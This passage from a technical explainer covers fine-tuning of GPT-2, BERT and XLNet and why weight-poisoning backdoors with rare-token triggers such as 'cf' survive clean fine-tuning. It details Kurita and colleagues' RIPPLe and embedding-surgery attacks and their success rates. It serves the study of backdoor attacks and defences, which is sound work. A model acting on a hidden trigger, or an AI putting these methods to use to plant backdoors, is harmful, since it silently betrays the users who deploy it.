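Because of its causal mask, GPT-2 can train on unaltered text and use every token as a target, while BERT uses only 15% of them.

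The drawback is that each token's vector contains no information about the words after it. Devlin and colleagues measured the effect by training a model of BERT's size from left to right on the same data. They compared it with a version of BERT that was also trained without the sentence-pair task. On SST-2, the left-to-right model had an accuracy of 92.1%, and the BERT version had 92.6%. The gap was much larger on SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The left-to-right model had an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, of 77.8, compared with 87.9 for the BERT version.

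Radford and colleagues collected about 8 million web pages, 40 gigabytes of text, by following links from Reddit posts that other users had rated well. They trained models of four sizes, from 12 layers and 117 million weights to 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They called only the largest GPT-2, but most people now use the name for all four. Radford and colleagues list the two smallest models at 117 and 345 million weights, while Zhang and colleagues give 124 and 355 million.

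The original GPT-2 experiments involved no fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues wrote each task as text for the model to continue. For example, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article to get a summary. With this method, GPT-2 answered questions on a passage about as well as several systems trained on 127,000 examples, but its summaries barely scored better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues left fine-tuning for later work, so there is no official procedure for turning GPT-2 into a classifier.

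### XLNet: tokens in a shuffled order

XLNet (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) can use the words on both sides of a token without needing a mask token. It learns to predict tokens one after another, as GPT-2 does, but in a random order. To predict "dog" in "my dog is hairy", it might have "my" and "hairy" available in one round of training and only "is" in another.

If $z$ is a random ordering of the positions, the loss is

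$$L_{\text{XLNet}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\sum_t \log p(x_{z_t} \mid x_{z_1}, \dots, x_{z_{t-1}})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ means the average over orderings. A text of four tokens has 24 of them. Only the order of prediction changes. The words keep their original positions, and an attention mask determines which tokens are available for each prediction.

Yang and colleagues also wanted to fix a second weakness in BERT's training, which they illustrate with "New York is a city". Suppose that both models have to predict "New" and "York". BERT predicts each from "is a city" alone. Let $c$ stand for those three words. BERT's training then maximises

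$$\log p(\text{New} \mid c) + \log p(\text{York} \mid c)$$

Nothing in this objective rewards BERT for choosing two words that fit together, so "Los York" could score quite well. If XLNet's random order puts "New" before "York", its objective is

$$\log p(\text{New} \mid c) + \log p(\text{York} \mid c, \text{New})$$

and it learns that the second word depends on the first.

Shuffling the prediction order requires two different vectors at each position, but an ordinary transformer has only one. To predict the token at position 2, the model needs a vector that contains the position but not the token, or it could copy the answer. To predict tokens later in the order, it needs a vector at position 2 that does contain the token.

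XLNet therefore keeps two vectors for each position during pre-training, which Yang and colleagues call two-stream attention. The content stream is an ordinary transformer in which each vector includes its own token. The query stream starts from the same learned vector at every position and attends only to tokens earlier in the shuffled order, never to its own. (The query stream is unrelated to the query vectors inside an attention head.) Both streams use the same weights, and the model makes its predictions from the query stream.

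Fine-tuning XLNet needs only the content stream, so the user drops the query stream. This leaves a normal transformer in which every token can attend to every other, because there is no longer a prediction order to enforce. As a classifier, XLNet is therefore closer to BERT than to GPT-2.

Predicting every token in a random order made training slow, so XLNet predicts only about the last sixth of each ordering, close to the 15% of tokens that BERT predicts. Its base and large versions match BERT's in number of layers, number of heads and vector size. The large version was trained on about 33 billion tokens, including a lot of web text, for five and a half days on 512 chips.

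Some of XLNet's advantage over BERT came from this extra data. To remove this difference, Yang and colleagues trained a large XLNet on BERT's data and compared it with the best of three BERT variants. XLNet scored 94.4% to BERT's 94.0% on SST-2, which tests sentiment classification, and 81.2% to 74.0% on RTE, a test of logical inference with only 2,500 training examples. The choice between the two models makes little difference to clean accuracy on sentiment classification, the task in many backdoor experiments.

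### Which vector the task layer reads

A pre-trained model outputs one vector per token. A classifier that assigns one label to the whole text needs a single vector, and the models differ in where that vector comes from.

BERT's task layer takes the final vector of the classification token as input, and this token has attended to the whole text. Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned, because pre-training used it only to classify sentence pairs.

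XLNet also has a classification token. Yang and colleagues write it at the start of the input, as in BERT, but *GPT-2*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's software library, describes XLNet's classifier as reading the last token. This implies that the library puts the classification token at the end. The other options listed on the page are averaging the vectors of all tokens and reading a classification token at a position the user specifies.

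In GPT-2, a classification token at the start of the text would be useless because it could attend only to itself. According to Devlin and colleagues, GPT-2's predecessor, GPT, was given a classification token only at fine-tuning, so the token's embedding had to be learned from the labelled data. A simpler method is to classify the text from the last token's output, since only that token attends to the entire text. GPT-2 classifiers in vLLM, a program for running language models, work this way.

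Other tasks need more than one vector:

- Named entity recognition means marking the names of people, places and organisations. Here the task layer labels every word separately. When BERT splits a word into pieces, Devlin and colleagues use the vector of the first piece.
- For SQuAD, fine-tuning adds only two new vectors, $S$ and $E$. The model takes the dot product of $S$ with every token's final vector, and a softmax over the results gives the probability that the answer starts there. $E$ does the same for the end of the answer.
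- For writing text, GPT-2 needs no task layer at all. The user fine-tunes it on examples of the desired text with the same next-token loss as in pre-training.

*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) explains that an attacker who doesn't know the downstream task can tamper with the classification token's vector to affect text classifiers, or with the vectors of all ordinary tokens to affect entity recognition.

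### A fine-tuning run, step by step

Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2 with settings very close to those Devlin and colleagues recommended. They trained for three epochs, or passes over the training data, with batches of 32 sentences and an initial learning rate of 0.00002. SST-2 has about 67,000 training sentences, so this took about 6,300 steps. BERT's pre-training took a million steps at a peak learning rate five times as high.

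The run starts from the downloaded weights and a new task layer with random weights. For two labels the task layer is a matrix $W$ with 2 rows and 768 columns, or 1,536 weights on top of BERT's 110 million. If $h$ is the output representation, the classifier's probabilities are

$$p = \text{softmax}(hW^T)$$

At first the task layer knows nothing about sentiment. It might give "a dull film" a probability of 0.5 for each label, which means a loss of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Let $y$ be the correct answer written as a vector, here $(1, 0)$ for negative. The gradients of the loss are then

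$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p - y)^T h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p - y)\,W$$

The first gradient gives the change to the task layer. The second gives the change needed in the output representation, and the chain rule carries this back through all 12 layers to the embeddings. Both contain the error $p - y$, which is $(-0.5, 0.5)$ in the example and shrinks as the classifier becomes more accurate.

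The program averages the gradients over the 32 sentences in the batch and updates all the weights at once. It does not use the plain rule of moving each weight in proportion to its gradient. Kurita and colleagues, like Devlin and colleagues, used a method called Adam, which keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient. Leaving out some small corrections, the update is

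$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

If a weight's gradient stays roughly the same from step to step, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 and the weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$, however small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the fraction is close to zero.

Kurita and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily during fine-tuning, so it averaged about 0.00001. Over 6,300 steps, a weight that moved in the same direction every time would change by about 0.06. Most weights change by less because their gradients fluctuate.

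Training a classifier produces gradients only for the embeddings of tokens that occur in the batch, because the classifier doesn't use embeddings to score candidate tokens. When GPT-2 is trained to generate text, its softmax covers all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The usual version uses the same embeddings for input and output, so each step produces at least a tiny gradient for every token's embedding.

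Fine-tuning is fast. Devlin and colleagues report that any of their results can be reproduced in at most an hour on one of Google's processors or a few hours on a graphics card, so they suggest trying several learning rates and keeping the model that does best on held-out examples. Training sets of more than 100,000 examples were much less sensitive to the settings than small ones. BERT-large sometimes failed to train on small datasets, so they restarted it several times with different random task layers and kept the best result. An attacker therefore can't know exactly which training run a published model will go through.

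### Training fewer weights

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task. This is manageable for BERT but takes a lot of compute and storage for a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Several methods need less of both because they freeze most of the weights, leaving them unchanged during training.

The simplest approach is to train only the task layer. Zhang and colleagues call this partial tuning. The pre-trained model then works as a fixed converter from text to vectors. Devlin and colleagues compared this approach with full fine-tuning on named entity recognition, although they put a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, on top of BERT instead of a single layer. This network reached an F1 score of 94.9 with the vectors from BERT's last layer and 96.1 with the joined vectors from the last four layers. Full fine-tuning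 reached 96.4.

Lower layers can also be trained more slowly instead of being frozen. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned XLNet on SQuAD, they gave each layer a learning rate 0.75 times that of the layer above, so the lowest of the 24 layers had a learning rate about 750 times smaller than the top one.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices alongside them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, guessed that the change needed to adapt a model to a task has a simple structure. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ they train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and compute with

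$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. If $B$ is 768 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 768, they have only 12,288 weights to train between them. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Adding these matrices to the query and value matrices in 12 layers gives about 295,000 trainable weights, which matches the 0.3 million that Hu and colleagues report for the base version of RoBERTa, a close successor to BERT. RoBERTa trained this way scored 95.1% on SST-2, compared with 94.8% for full fine-tuning in earlier work. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

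The user can keep $B$ and $A$ as a separate adapter file or add their product to $W_0$. A merged model has the same shape and speed as the original, and someone who downloads it sees only a full set of weights. Older adapters instead insert extra layers into the network. Hu and colleagues found that these layers slowed GPT-2 by 20% to 30% on single short texts.

Prompt tuning freezes the whole network and trains a few extra vectors placed before the text's embeddings. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, call these vectors soft prompts. They act like an instruction at the start of the text, but training can give them values that no real word's embedding has. P-tuning is similar, and P-tuning v2 adds trainable vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. Wei and colleagues report that P-tuning trains about 0.01% of the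 model's parameters and P-tuning v2 trains 0.1% to 3%.

*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compares several of these methods on untampered BERT models and reports the SST-2 accuracies below.

| Method | What the user trains | What stays frozen | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights and the task layer | Nothing | 93.0% |
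| Task layer only | The task layer | The whole pre-trained model | Not tested |
| LoRA | Thin matrices beside the original ones | All original weights | 92.8% |
| Prompt tuning | A few vectors at the input | All original weights | 91.2% |
| P-tuning v2 | Vectors at every layer | All original weights | 92.7% |

The differences in accuracy are surprisingly small, given that *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of such methods, reports that prompt tuning matches full fine-tuning only in models of around 10 billion weights. The survey's finding comes from SuperGLUE, a collection of harder tests, while SST-2 is easy enough that even a weak method does well. Someone building a sentiment filter would lose little accuracy with any method in the table, but Zhao and colleagues also found that freezing most of the weights makes a backdoor more likely to survive.

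### Where the three models stand in 2026

The largest GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but its basic design now dominates text generation. Today's chatbots and agents still use its causal attention and next-token prediction. Encoders, the models in BERT's line, turn text into vectors and don't generate it. *UltraBERT* (2026) observes that they have developed more slowly. Newer encoders have mostly kept BERT's masked-word task, and XLNet's shuffled order did not become standard.

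Small encoders are still common in working systems. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) calls them "the workhorse of production NLP" (natural language processing) and lists classification, named entity recognition and search among their uses. In search, the encoder turns documents and queries into vectors, and the system returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Many chatbots use this kind of search to find documents before they answer.

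*NeoMME* (2026) names three newer alternatives to BERT: ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT, which handle longer texts or more languages. How much newer models improve on BERT depends on the task, according to figures in *ModernELECTRA*. On GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes SST-2, BERT-base scores 84.7, RoBERTa 86.4 and DeBERTaV3, another successor, 88.1. On a set of search tests, however, DeBERTaV3 scores only 20.2, while BERT, though eight years old, scores 38.9, close to ModernBERT's 41.6.

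Small encoders are still useful alongside large text generators. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared pairs of models that had the same size and training data but different training objectives. The encoders were better at classification and search, and the next-token models were better at generating text. Further training on the other objective did not close the gap. The encoders' advantage is clearest below about a billion weights. There are few larger encoders to compare, and developers often convert a large text generator into an encoder by removing its causal mask and training it on masked words.

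The method for adapting an encoder has hardly changed since 2018. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes adding a small classification layer and training on a few thousand examples. Users of large text generators often write an instruction instead of training the model, much as Radford and colleagues did with "TL;DR:", so the downloaded weights stay unchanged.

When an instruction isn't enough, LoRA is one of the most common choices because full fine-tuning needs so much memory, according to *DAgent* (2025). Users don't always train the adapter themselves. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of ready-made adapters are publicly available. Someone who combines one of these with a downloaded model has to trust two files, possibly from different strangers, and may never train on clean data.

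## Why fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place

The trigger "cf" still worked after about 6,300 training steps on clean film reviews, even though each step could change every weight in the network. The usual explanation is that a large network has room for a second behaviour, that the user's training doesn't penalise it, and that fine-tuning moves the weights too little to remove it by accident. The last claim is weaker than it looks, and the three together don't guarantee that a backdoor survives.

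### Room for a second behaviour

Zhang and colleagues describe a tampered model as a network that computes the same function as the untampered model on ordinary text and a function chosen by the attacker on text containing the trigger. Their argument that a transformer can compute both relies on a theorem that Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019).

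According to the theorem, a transformer can approximate any continuous function that turns one sequence of vectors into another, for inputs from a bounded range, with an average error as small as desired. Each layer needs only two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units in the feed-forward network. The version that Zhang and colleagues cite covers only functions for which reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. A second version removes this limit by adding learned position vectors.

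The proof constructs a network that works like a lookup table. Some layers round the input to a point on a grid, attention layers give each token a number that identifies the whole text around it, and the remaining layers convert each number into the desired output. Such a network can store one output for "a lifeless movie" and an unrelated one for "a cf lifeless movie".

The table is enormous, though. For $n$ tokens, $d$ numbers per vector and a grid spacing of $\delta$, the number of layers grows like

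$$n\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\right)^{dn}$$

BERT-base represents an 11-token sentence with 11 × 768 = 8,448 numbers. Even if the grid distinguishes only two values per number, the formula gives a layer count with more than 2,500 digits, while BERT-base has 12 layers. Yun and colleagues show that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, and they doubt that transformers of fixed depth can carry out the attention step of the proof exactly.

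The theorem shows that some transformer can contain both functions. It doesn't show that BERT can, that training would find the right weights, or that those weights would last through further training. Zhang and colleagues add two conditions, "proper training" and little overlap between clean and triggered texts, but the first assumes that training finds the right weights, which is the hard part to prove.

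Experiments give a better reason to believe that the network has spare capacity. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) adapted BERT to various tasks purely by setting some of its pre-trained weights to zero. They could zero anywhere from 1% to 40% of the weights with little loss of performance. Evidently, many different settings of the weights do the same job about equally well. An attacker needs only one that also contains a backdoor, and the film-review classifier shows that such settings exist.

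A backdoor can take up room that a model needs for its ordinary work. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put backdoors into models that work as programming agents. The largest, with 30 billion weights, solved 101 of 300 software tasks before the tampering and 20 afterwards. Some of that drop may come from the particular training they used rather than from a lack of room.

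### What the fine-tuning loss leaves out

Fine-tuning minimises the average loss over the user's labelled texts, none of which contains the trigger. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on these texts have the same loss, even if only one has a backdoor.

For example, suppose a simple classifier computes a score $w_1 s + w_2 t$, where $s$ measures how friendly the words are and $t$ is 1 if the text contains "cf" and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the probability of a positive label and $y$ is the correct answer, the gradient for $w_2$ is $(p-y)\,t$, which is zero for every clean text. If an attacker sets $w_2$ to 8, it will still be 8 after any number of clean training steps.

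In a transformer, hardly any weights apart from the trigger's own embedding serve the trigger alone, because the same matrices process every token. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore changes the weights that a backdoor uses, but those changes aren't aimed at removing the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) makes this objection to plain fine-tuning as a defence. In its experiments, fine-tuning on all the available clean data often left the model in a region of weight space where the loss on triggered inputs was still low.

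### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Radiya-Dixit and Wang compared BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on eight tasks. Using a measure based on the absolute differences between weights, they found that fine-tuning moved the attention matrices by 0.1 to 3.3 units. That is between 0.2% and 8% of the distance between the pre-trained matrices and a random starting point, which is about 42 units. Fine-tuning also turned the matrices by less than 5 degrees, whereas two unrelated matrices are about 90 degrees apart. The distance moved grew with the number of training steps, and was smallest on RTE (234 steps) and largest on MNLI (36,816 steps).

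This closeness does not by itself explain why backdoors survive, although people often cite it as the reason, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect. Moving BERT's weights by the same few units takes it from having no information about the labels to classifying film reviews with 93% accuracy.

Fine-tuning also changed the value matrices and the matrix $W^O$, which determine what a token contributes, considerably more than the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights. Freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the F1 score was 89.3 with frozen embeddings and 89.4 without freezing.

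Several studies looked at the layers' outputs instead of their weights, and they agree that most of the change happens near the top:

- *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found little change in the lower layers. Even in the higher layers, the new representations had a correlation above 0.5 with the old ones.
- In *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023), layers 1 to 6 stayed similar across fine-tuned BERT models, while layers 7 to 12 drifted apart.
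- *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) compared attention weights before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most on every task but one.
- *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model with 40 layers. The average shift was below 1 in most of the first 35 layers and rose above 12 in the last five.

Training only the upper layers can also give nearly the same accuracy as training the whole model. According to *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024), training only layers 9 to 12 and the task layer gave 97.43% accuracy on Yelp reviews, compared with 97.87% for training the whole model. Training only layer 12 and the task layer gave 93.11%.

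These results are weaker evidence about how the weights changed than they seem. A layer's output changes whenever the layers below it change, so shifts in output would build up towards the top even if every layer's weights moved equally. Radiya-Dixit and Wang measured the change in the weights themselves in two ways, with conflicting results. The deeper layers moved further in absolute terms but turned through a smaller angle.

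Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, conclude that fine-tuning shifts only the top layers, although they too measured outputs. They also observed, more directly, that when they planted a backdoor throughout BERT, fine-tuning weakened it only in the top few layers.

### What one training step does to a backdoor

Whether a small move harms the backdoor depends on its direction. Kurita and colleagues worked this out for a single step. Let $L_P$ again be the trigger loss, which is low when triggered texts get the attacker's label. If the weights change by a small amount $\Delta$, the trigger loss changes by roughly its gradient times that amount:

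$$L_P(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_P(\theta) + \nabla L_P(\theta) \cdot \Delta$$

A plain fine-tuning step has $\Delta = -\eta \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)$. Substituting this gives

$$L_P(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{FT}) - L_P(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}$$

The sign of the dot product therefore determines whether the trigger loss rises or falls. Suppose a network has two weights and a trigger loss of 0.5, which gives the attacker's label a probability of 61%. The learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient of the trigger loss is $(2, 1)$.

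| Fine-tuning gradient | Dot product | Change in trigger loss | Probability of the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 | rises to 82% |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | stays at 61% |
| (−2, 1) | −3 | +0.3 | falls to 45% |

A fine-tuning step that improves the user's classifier also strengthens the backdoor if the gradients of the fine-tuning and backdoor losses have a positive inner product, and weakens it if the product is negative. Kurita and colleagues therefore built an attack that penalises negative products.

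The formula ignores terms in $\eta^2$, which matter when the attacker has trained the backdoor thoroughly. The trigger loss is then close to a minimum and its gradient close to zero, so the first fine-tuning steps barely weaken the backdoor. But the loss can only stay level or rise from a minimum, and small increases can add up over thousands of steps.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while most people use Adam. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. On the first step it turns $(1, -2)$ into roughly $(1, -1)$, so the dot product with $(2, 1)$ becomes about 1 instead of 0.

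The new task layer provides a natural example of a positive product. It also raises an obvious puzzle, since the user creates this layer with random weights after the attacker has finished. Suppose that it starts by giving each label a probability of 0.5, and that the batch has equally many positive and negative reviews. Write $h_t$ for the output representation of a triggered review, and $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ for the average representations of clean positive and negative reviews. From the gradient formula for the task layer, the dot product over its weights comes to

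$$\tfrac{1}{4}\, h_t \cdot (\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)$$

The task layer labels the triggered review positive if its vector resembles those of positive reviews more than those of negative ones. If an attacker has arranged that resemblance, the user's own clean examples will train the task layer to label such vectors positive. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their attack worked with different task layers: most task layers are so simple that they give nearby vectors the same label.

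For products near zero, the best evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a network for 10 epochs on data that included triggered images, then for 100 epochs on clean images only. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The angle between the gradients of the clean and backdoor tasks was 71 degrees after the first stage and 73 after the second. They count about 70 degrees as perpendicular, which is a generous threshold because the cosine of 73 degrees is about 0.3.

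They also extend the argument from one step to a whole training run. If $\theta_b$ are the weights with the backdoor and $\theta_c$ those after clean training, the output for a triggered input $x_b$ is approximately

$$f(x_b, \theta_c) \approx f(x_b, \theta_b) + \nabla f(x_b, \theta_b) \cdot (\theta_c - \theta_b)$$

If the total change in the weights is perpendicular to the gradient, the last term is zero and the output stays the same. This proof treats the network as linear in its weights and assumes, rather than shows, that the change is perpendicular, so it is more useful for explaining why a backdoor survived than for predicting whether one will.

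### A trigger that never occurs in the user's data

One group of weights needs no such assumption. In a classifier, the gradient for the embedding $e_t$ of token $t$ is a sum over the positions where $t$ occurs:

$$\frac{\partial L_{FT}}{\partial e_t} = \sum_{i:\ \text{token}_i = t} \frac{\partial L_{FT}}{\partial x_i}$$

If "cf" never occurs in the fine-tuning data, the sum is empty and the gradient is exactly zero. Adam's running averages for this embedding also stay at zero, so the embedding doesn't change.

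Weight decay can still change it. This common addition to training shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever its gradient. With a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00002, the embedding loses a fraction of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per step. After 6,300 steps what remains is

$$(1 - 2 \times 10^{-7})^{6300} \approx 0.9987$$

The embedding has shrunk by about 0.13%, or half that if the learning rate falls steadily to zero, and its direction is unchanged. Kurita and colleagues' attack still succeeded 100% of the time with a weight decay of 0.00001, but that was a very mild test because the decay was a thousand times weaker than the one in this calculation.

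The calculation holds for AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. If a program adds the decay to the gradient, Adam rescales the two together. Each entry of the unseen embedding could then move towards zero by up to about 0.06 over the run, enough to bring any smaller entry to zero.

Kurita and colleagues expected the embeddings of rare words to change little during fine-tuning because their gradients are close to zero. But Adam largely cancels out the size of a gradient, so if a rare token does appear in the data, its embedding is preserved mainly because the token appears so seldom. With Adam's usual settings, one occurrence moves each entry of the embedding by up to about 32 times the learning rate, spread over the following steps, or about 0.0006 at a learning rate of 0.00002. A few occurrences would therefore change the embedding little, while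 a common word's embedding would receive such updates throughout the run.

GPT-2 is an exception when the user trains it to generate text, because it also uses its input embeddings to score the next token. If the model gives a token absent from the fine-tuning data a probability $p_t$ at a position whose final vector is $h$, that position adds $p_t h$ to the gradient for the token's embedding, so each step pushes the embedding slightly away from $h$. Even if the gradient is tiny, Adam can move the embedding by nearly a full learning rate per step when the gradient's direction stays the same.

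The same happens in BERT if the user continues the masked-word training on their own texts before adding a task layer. A classifier built on GPT-2 doesn't use the softmax over the vocabulary, so an absent token's embedding has a gradient of zero, as in a BERT classifier.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage a backdoor even if it leaves the trigger's embedding unchanged because, as Li and colleagues point out, it may change the connections that act on that embedding. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an earlier skill while training on a new task because both depend on the same weights. Here the earlier skill is responding to the trigger, and the new task is the user's classification task.

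A backdoor can fail after fine-tuning even if the trigger's own effect stays the same. Suppose the trigger "cf" adds 6 points to the score for a positive label and the words of a hostile review subtract 4. The total is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. If fine-tuning makes the classifier more sensitive to hostile words, so that they subtract 7, the total falls to −1 and the probability to 27%.

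In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), further training of speech models on clean recordings erased backdoors that affected speech recognition and the classification of a speaker's age or gender, but only weakened one that affected the classification of emotions. The paper suggests that a backdoor disappears when the attacker's label clearly contradicts the true one. A frightened voice could pass for an angry one, so clean training would do less to remove the emotion backdoor. This hypothesis fits a conjecture by Kurita and colleagues that spam detection was their hardest target because spam e-mails contain such obvious signs of being spam.

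A backdoor is therefore most likely to survive fine-tuning when its trigger is absent from the user's data, the training is short and uses a low learning rate, and the attacker's label isn't too implausible. Freezing most of the weights also helps it survive. Kurita and colleagues and Li and colleagues both saw backdoors weaken at higher learning rates.

Ordinary backdoors in newer models can fade quickly too. Zhan and colleagues measured a negative dot product in all three programming models they tested, and 3,000 clean updates cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. The backdoors faded even though they were nearly perfect at the start, with a trigger loss below 0.0001. The researchers warn that the one-step formula can't predict a whole training run, because the gradients change direction as training continues.

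## Backdoors built for a task the attacker knows

In 2020 and 2021 several research groups designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning on clean data for a task that the attacker knows or can guess. Kurita and colleagues began this work with the attack on the film-review classifier.

### Choosing weights that someone else will train

Kurita and colleagues write the attacker's problem as one optimisation inside another:

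$$\theta_P = \arg\min L_P\big(\arg\min L_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

"Arg min" means the weights that make a loss as small as possible. The inner problem is the user's fine-tuning run, which starts from $\theta$ and lowers the task loss $L_{FT}$. The outer problem is to find a $\theta$ from which that run ends at weights with a low trigger loss $L_P$. Ordinary gradient descent can't solve this directly, because the attacker would have to work out how each small change in $\theta$ affects the result of thousands of fine-tuning steps.

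An obvious shortcut is to ignore the inner problem and train the model on triggered examples until the backdoor works. Kurita and colleagues used this plain poisoning as their baseline and called it BadNet, after the attack on image classifiers. Fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor, and training on triggered examples may damage what the model learned in pre-training, leaving the user with a poor classifier. Both problems arise because the two losses can push the weights in opposite directions.

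### RIPPLe and embedding surgery

RIPPLe, short for Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning, adds a penalty for such conflicts to the attacker's loss. The penalty applies only when the gradients of the trigger loss and the fine-tuning loss have a negative dot product, which means a fine-tuning step would weaken the backdoor. The penalty is proportional to the size of that product. If the trigger loss has the gradient (2, 1), a fine-tuning gradient of (1, 1) adds no penalty, but one of (−2, 1) gives a dot product of −3 and a penalty proportional to 3. An attacker without the user's data estimates the fine-tuning gradient from a substitute dataset.

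The penalty only looks one step ahead, so the case for RIPPLe rests on experiments.

Embedding surgery exploits how little a rare token's embedding changes during fine-tuning. Before RIPPLe starts, the attacker replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class. For positive IMDb film reviews, these included "great", "excellent", "wonderful" and "7", the last presumably from ratings out of ten. The rest of the network then processes the trigger "cf" roughly as it would a word of general praise.

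The typical words made less sense for spam detection, where the target class is legitimate mail. In the Enron collection of company e-mails, they included "vince", "louise" and two pieces of the company's name. In Lingspam, another e-mail collection, they included "language" and "linguistics". These words are specific to one company or group of correspondents, so they are unlikely to make mail look legitimate elsewhere.

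### Results on sentiment, toxicity and spam

Kurita and colleagues tested these attacks on BERT-base with three tasks: classifying sentiment (SST-2), detecting toxic posts (OffensEval) and detecting spam (Enron). The attacker wanted the model to classify triggered texts as positive, non-toxic or legitimate. The table gives the attack success rate followed by the clean score, which is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for the other two tasks. All results are for the standard learning rate of 0.00002.

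| Task | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 itself | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.1 | 100 / 92.3 |
| Sentiment | IMDb | 14.5 / 83.1 | 99.8 / 92.7 | 100 / 92.2 |
| Sentiment | Yelp | 100 / 90.8 | 100 / 92.4 | 100 / 92.3 |
| Sentiment | Amazon | 100 / 91.4 | 100 / 92.2 | 100 / 92.4 |
| Toxicity | OffensEval itself | 99.2 / 78.3 | 100 / 79.3 | 100 / 79.3 |
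| Toxicity | Jigsaw | 74.2 / 81.2 | 80.4 / 79.4 | 96.7 / 80.7 |
| Toxicity | Twitter | 79.5 / 77.3 | 87.1 / 79.7 | 100 / 80.9 |
| Spam | Enron itself | 97.1 / 41.0 | 0.4 / 98.8 | 57.8 / 98.8 |
| Spam | Lingspam | 97.3 / 41.0 | 24.5 / 68.1 | 60.5 / 68.8 |

Untampered models scored 4.2 / 92.9 on sentiment, 7.3 / 80.2 on toxicity and 0.4 / 99.0 on spam.

The most striking difference came with IMDb as the substitute for SST-2, where plain poisoning scored only 14.5% and lowered the user's accuracy by almost 10 points, while RIPPLe scored 99.8% with hardly any loss. But plain poisoning scored 100% in the other three sentiment rows, and when Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), who are not the group behind XLNet, repeated the IMDb test in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, it scored 94.2% with no loss of clean accuracy.

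The gap was large in the opposite direction, when the attacker had SST-2 and the user trained on the much longer IMDb reviews. Plain poisoning reached 34.6% and RIPPLe with surgery reached 98.2%, although the latter lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 88.6%.

Kurita and colleagues also attacked XLNet on SST-2 and reached the same overall conclusion. RIPPLe scored at least 97% with every dataset, with or without surgery. Plain poisoning reached 94.9% with IMDb this time, but only 50.5% with Yelp. Plain poisoning therefore often survives fine-tuning at the standard settings, but the dataset it fails with changes from one experiment to the next, so RIPPLe's advantage on sentiment is mostly its reliability.

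On toxicity detection, embedding surgery made more difference than the gradient penalty. With substitute data, RIPPLe alone gained 6 to 8 points over plain poisoning, and surgery added 13 to 16 more. Kurita and colleagues write that RIPPLe harms clean performance less than plain poisoning on all the tasks, but their Jigsaw results are an exception.

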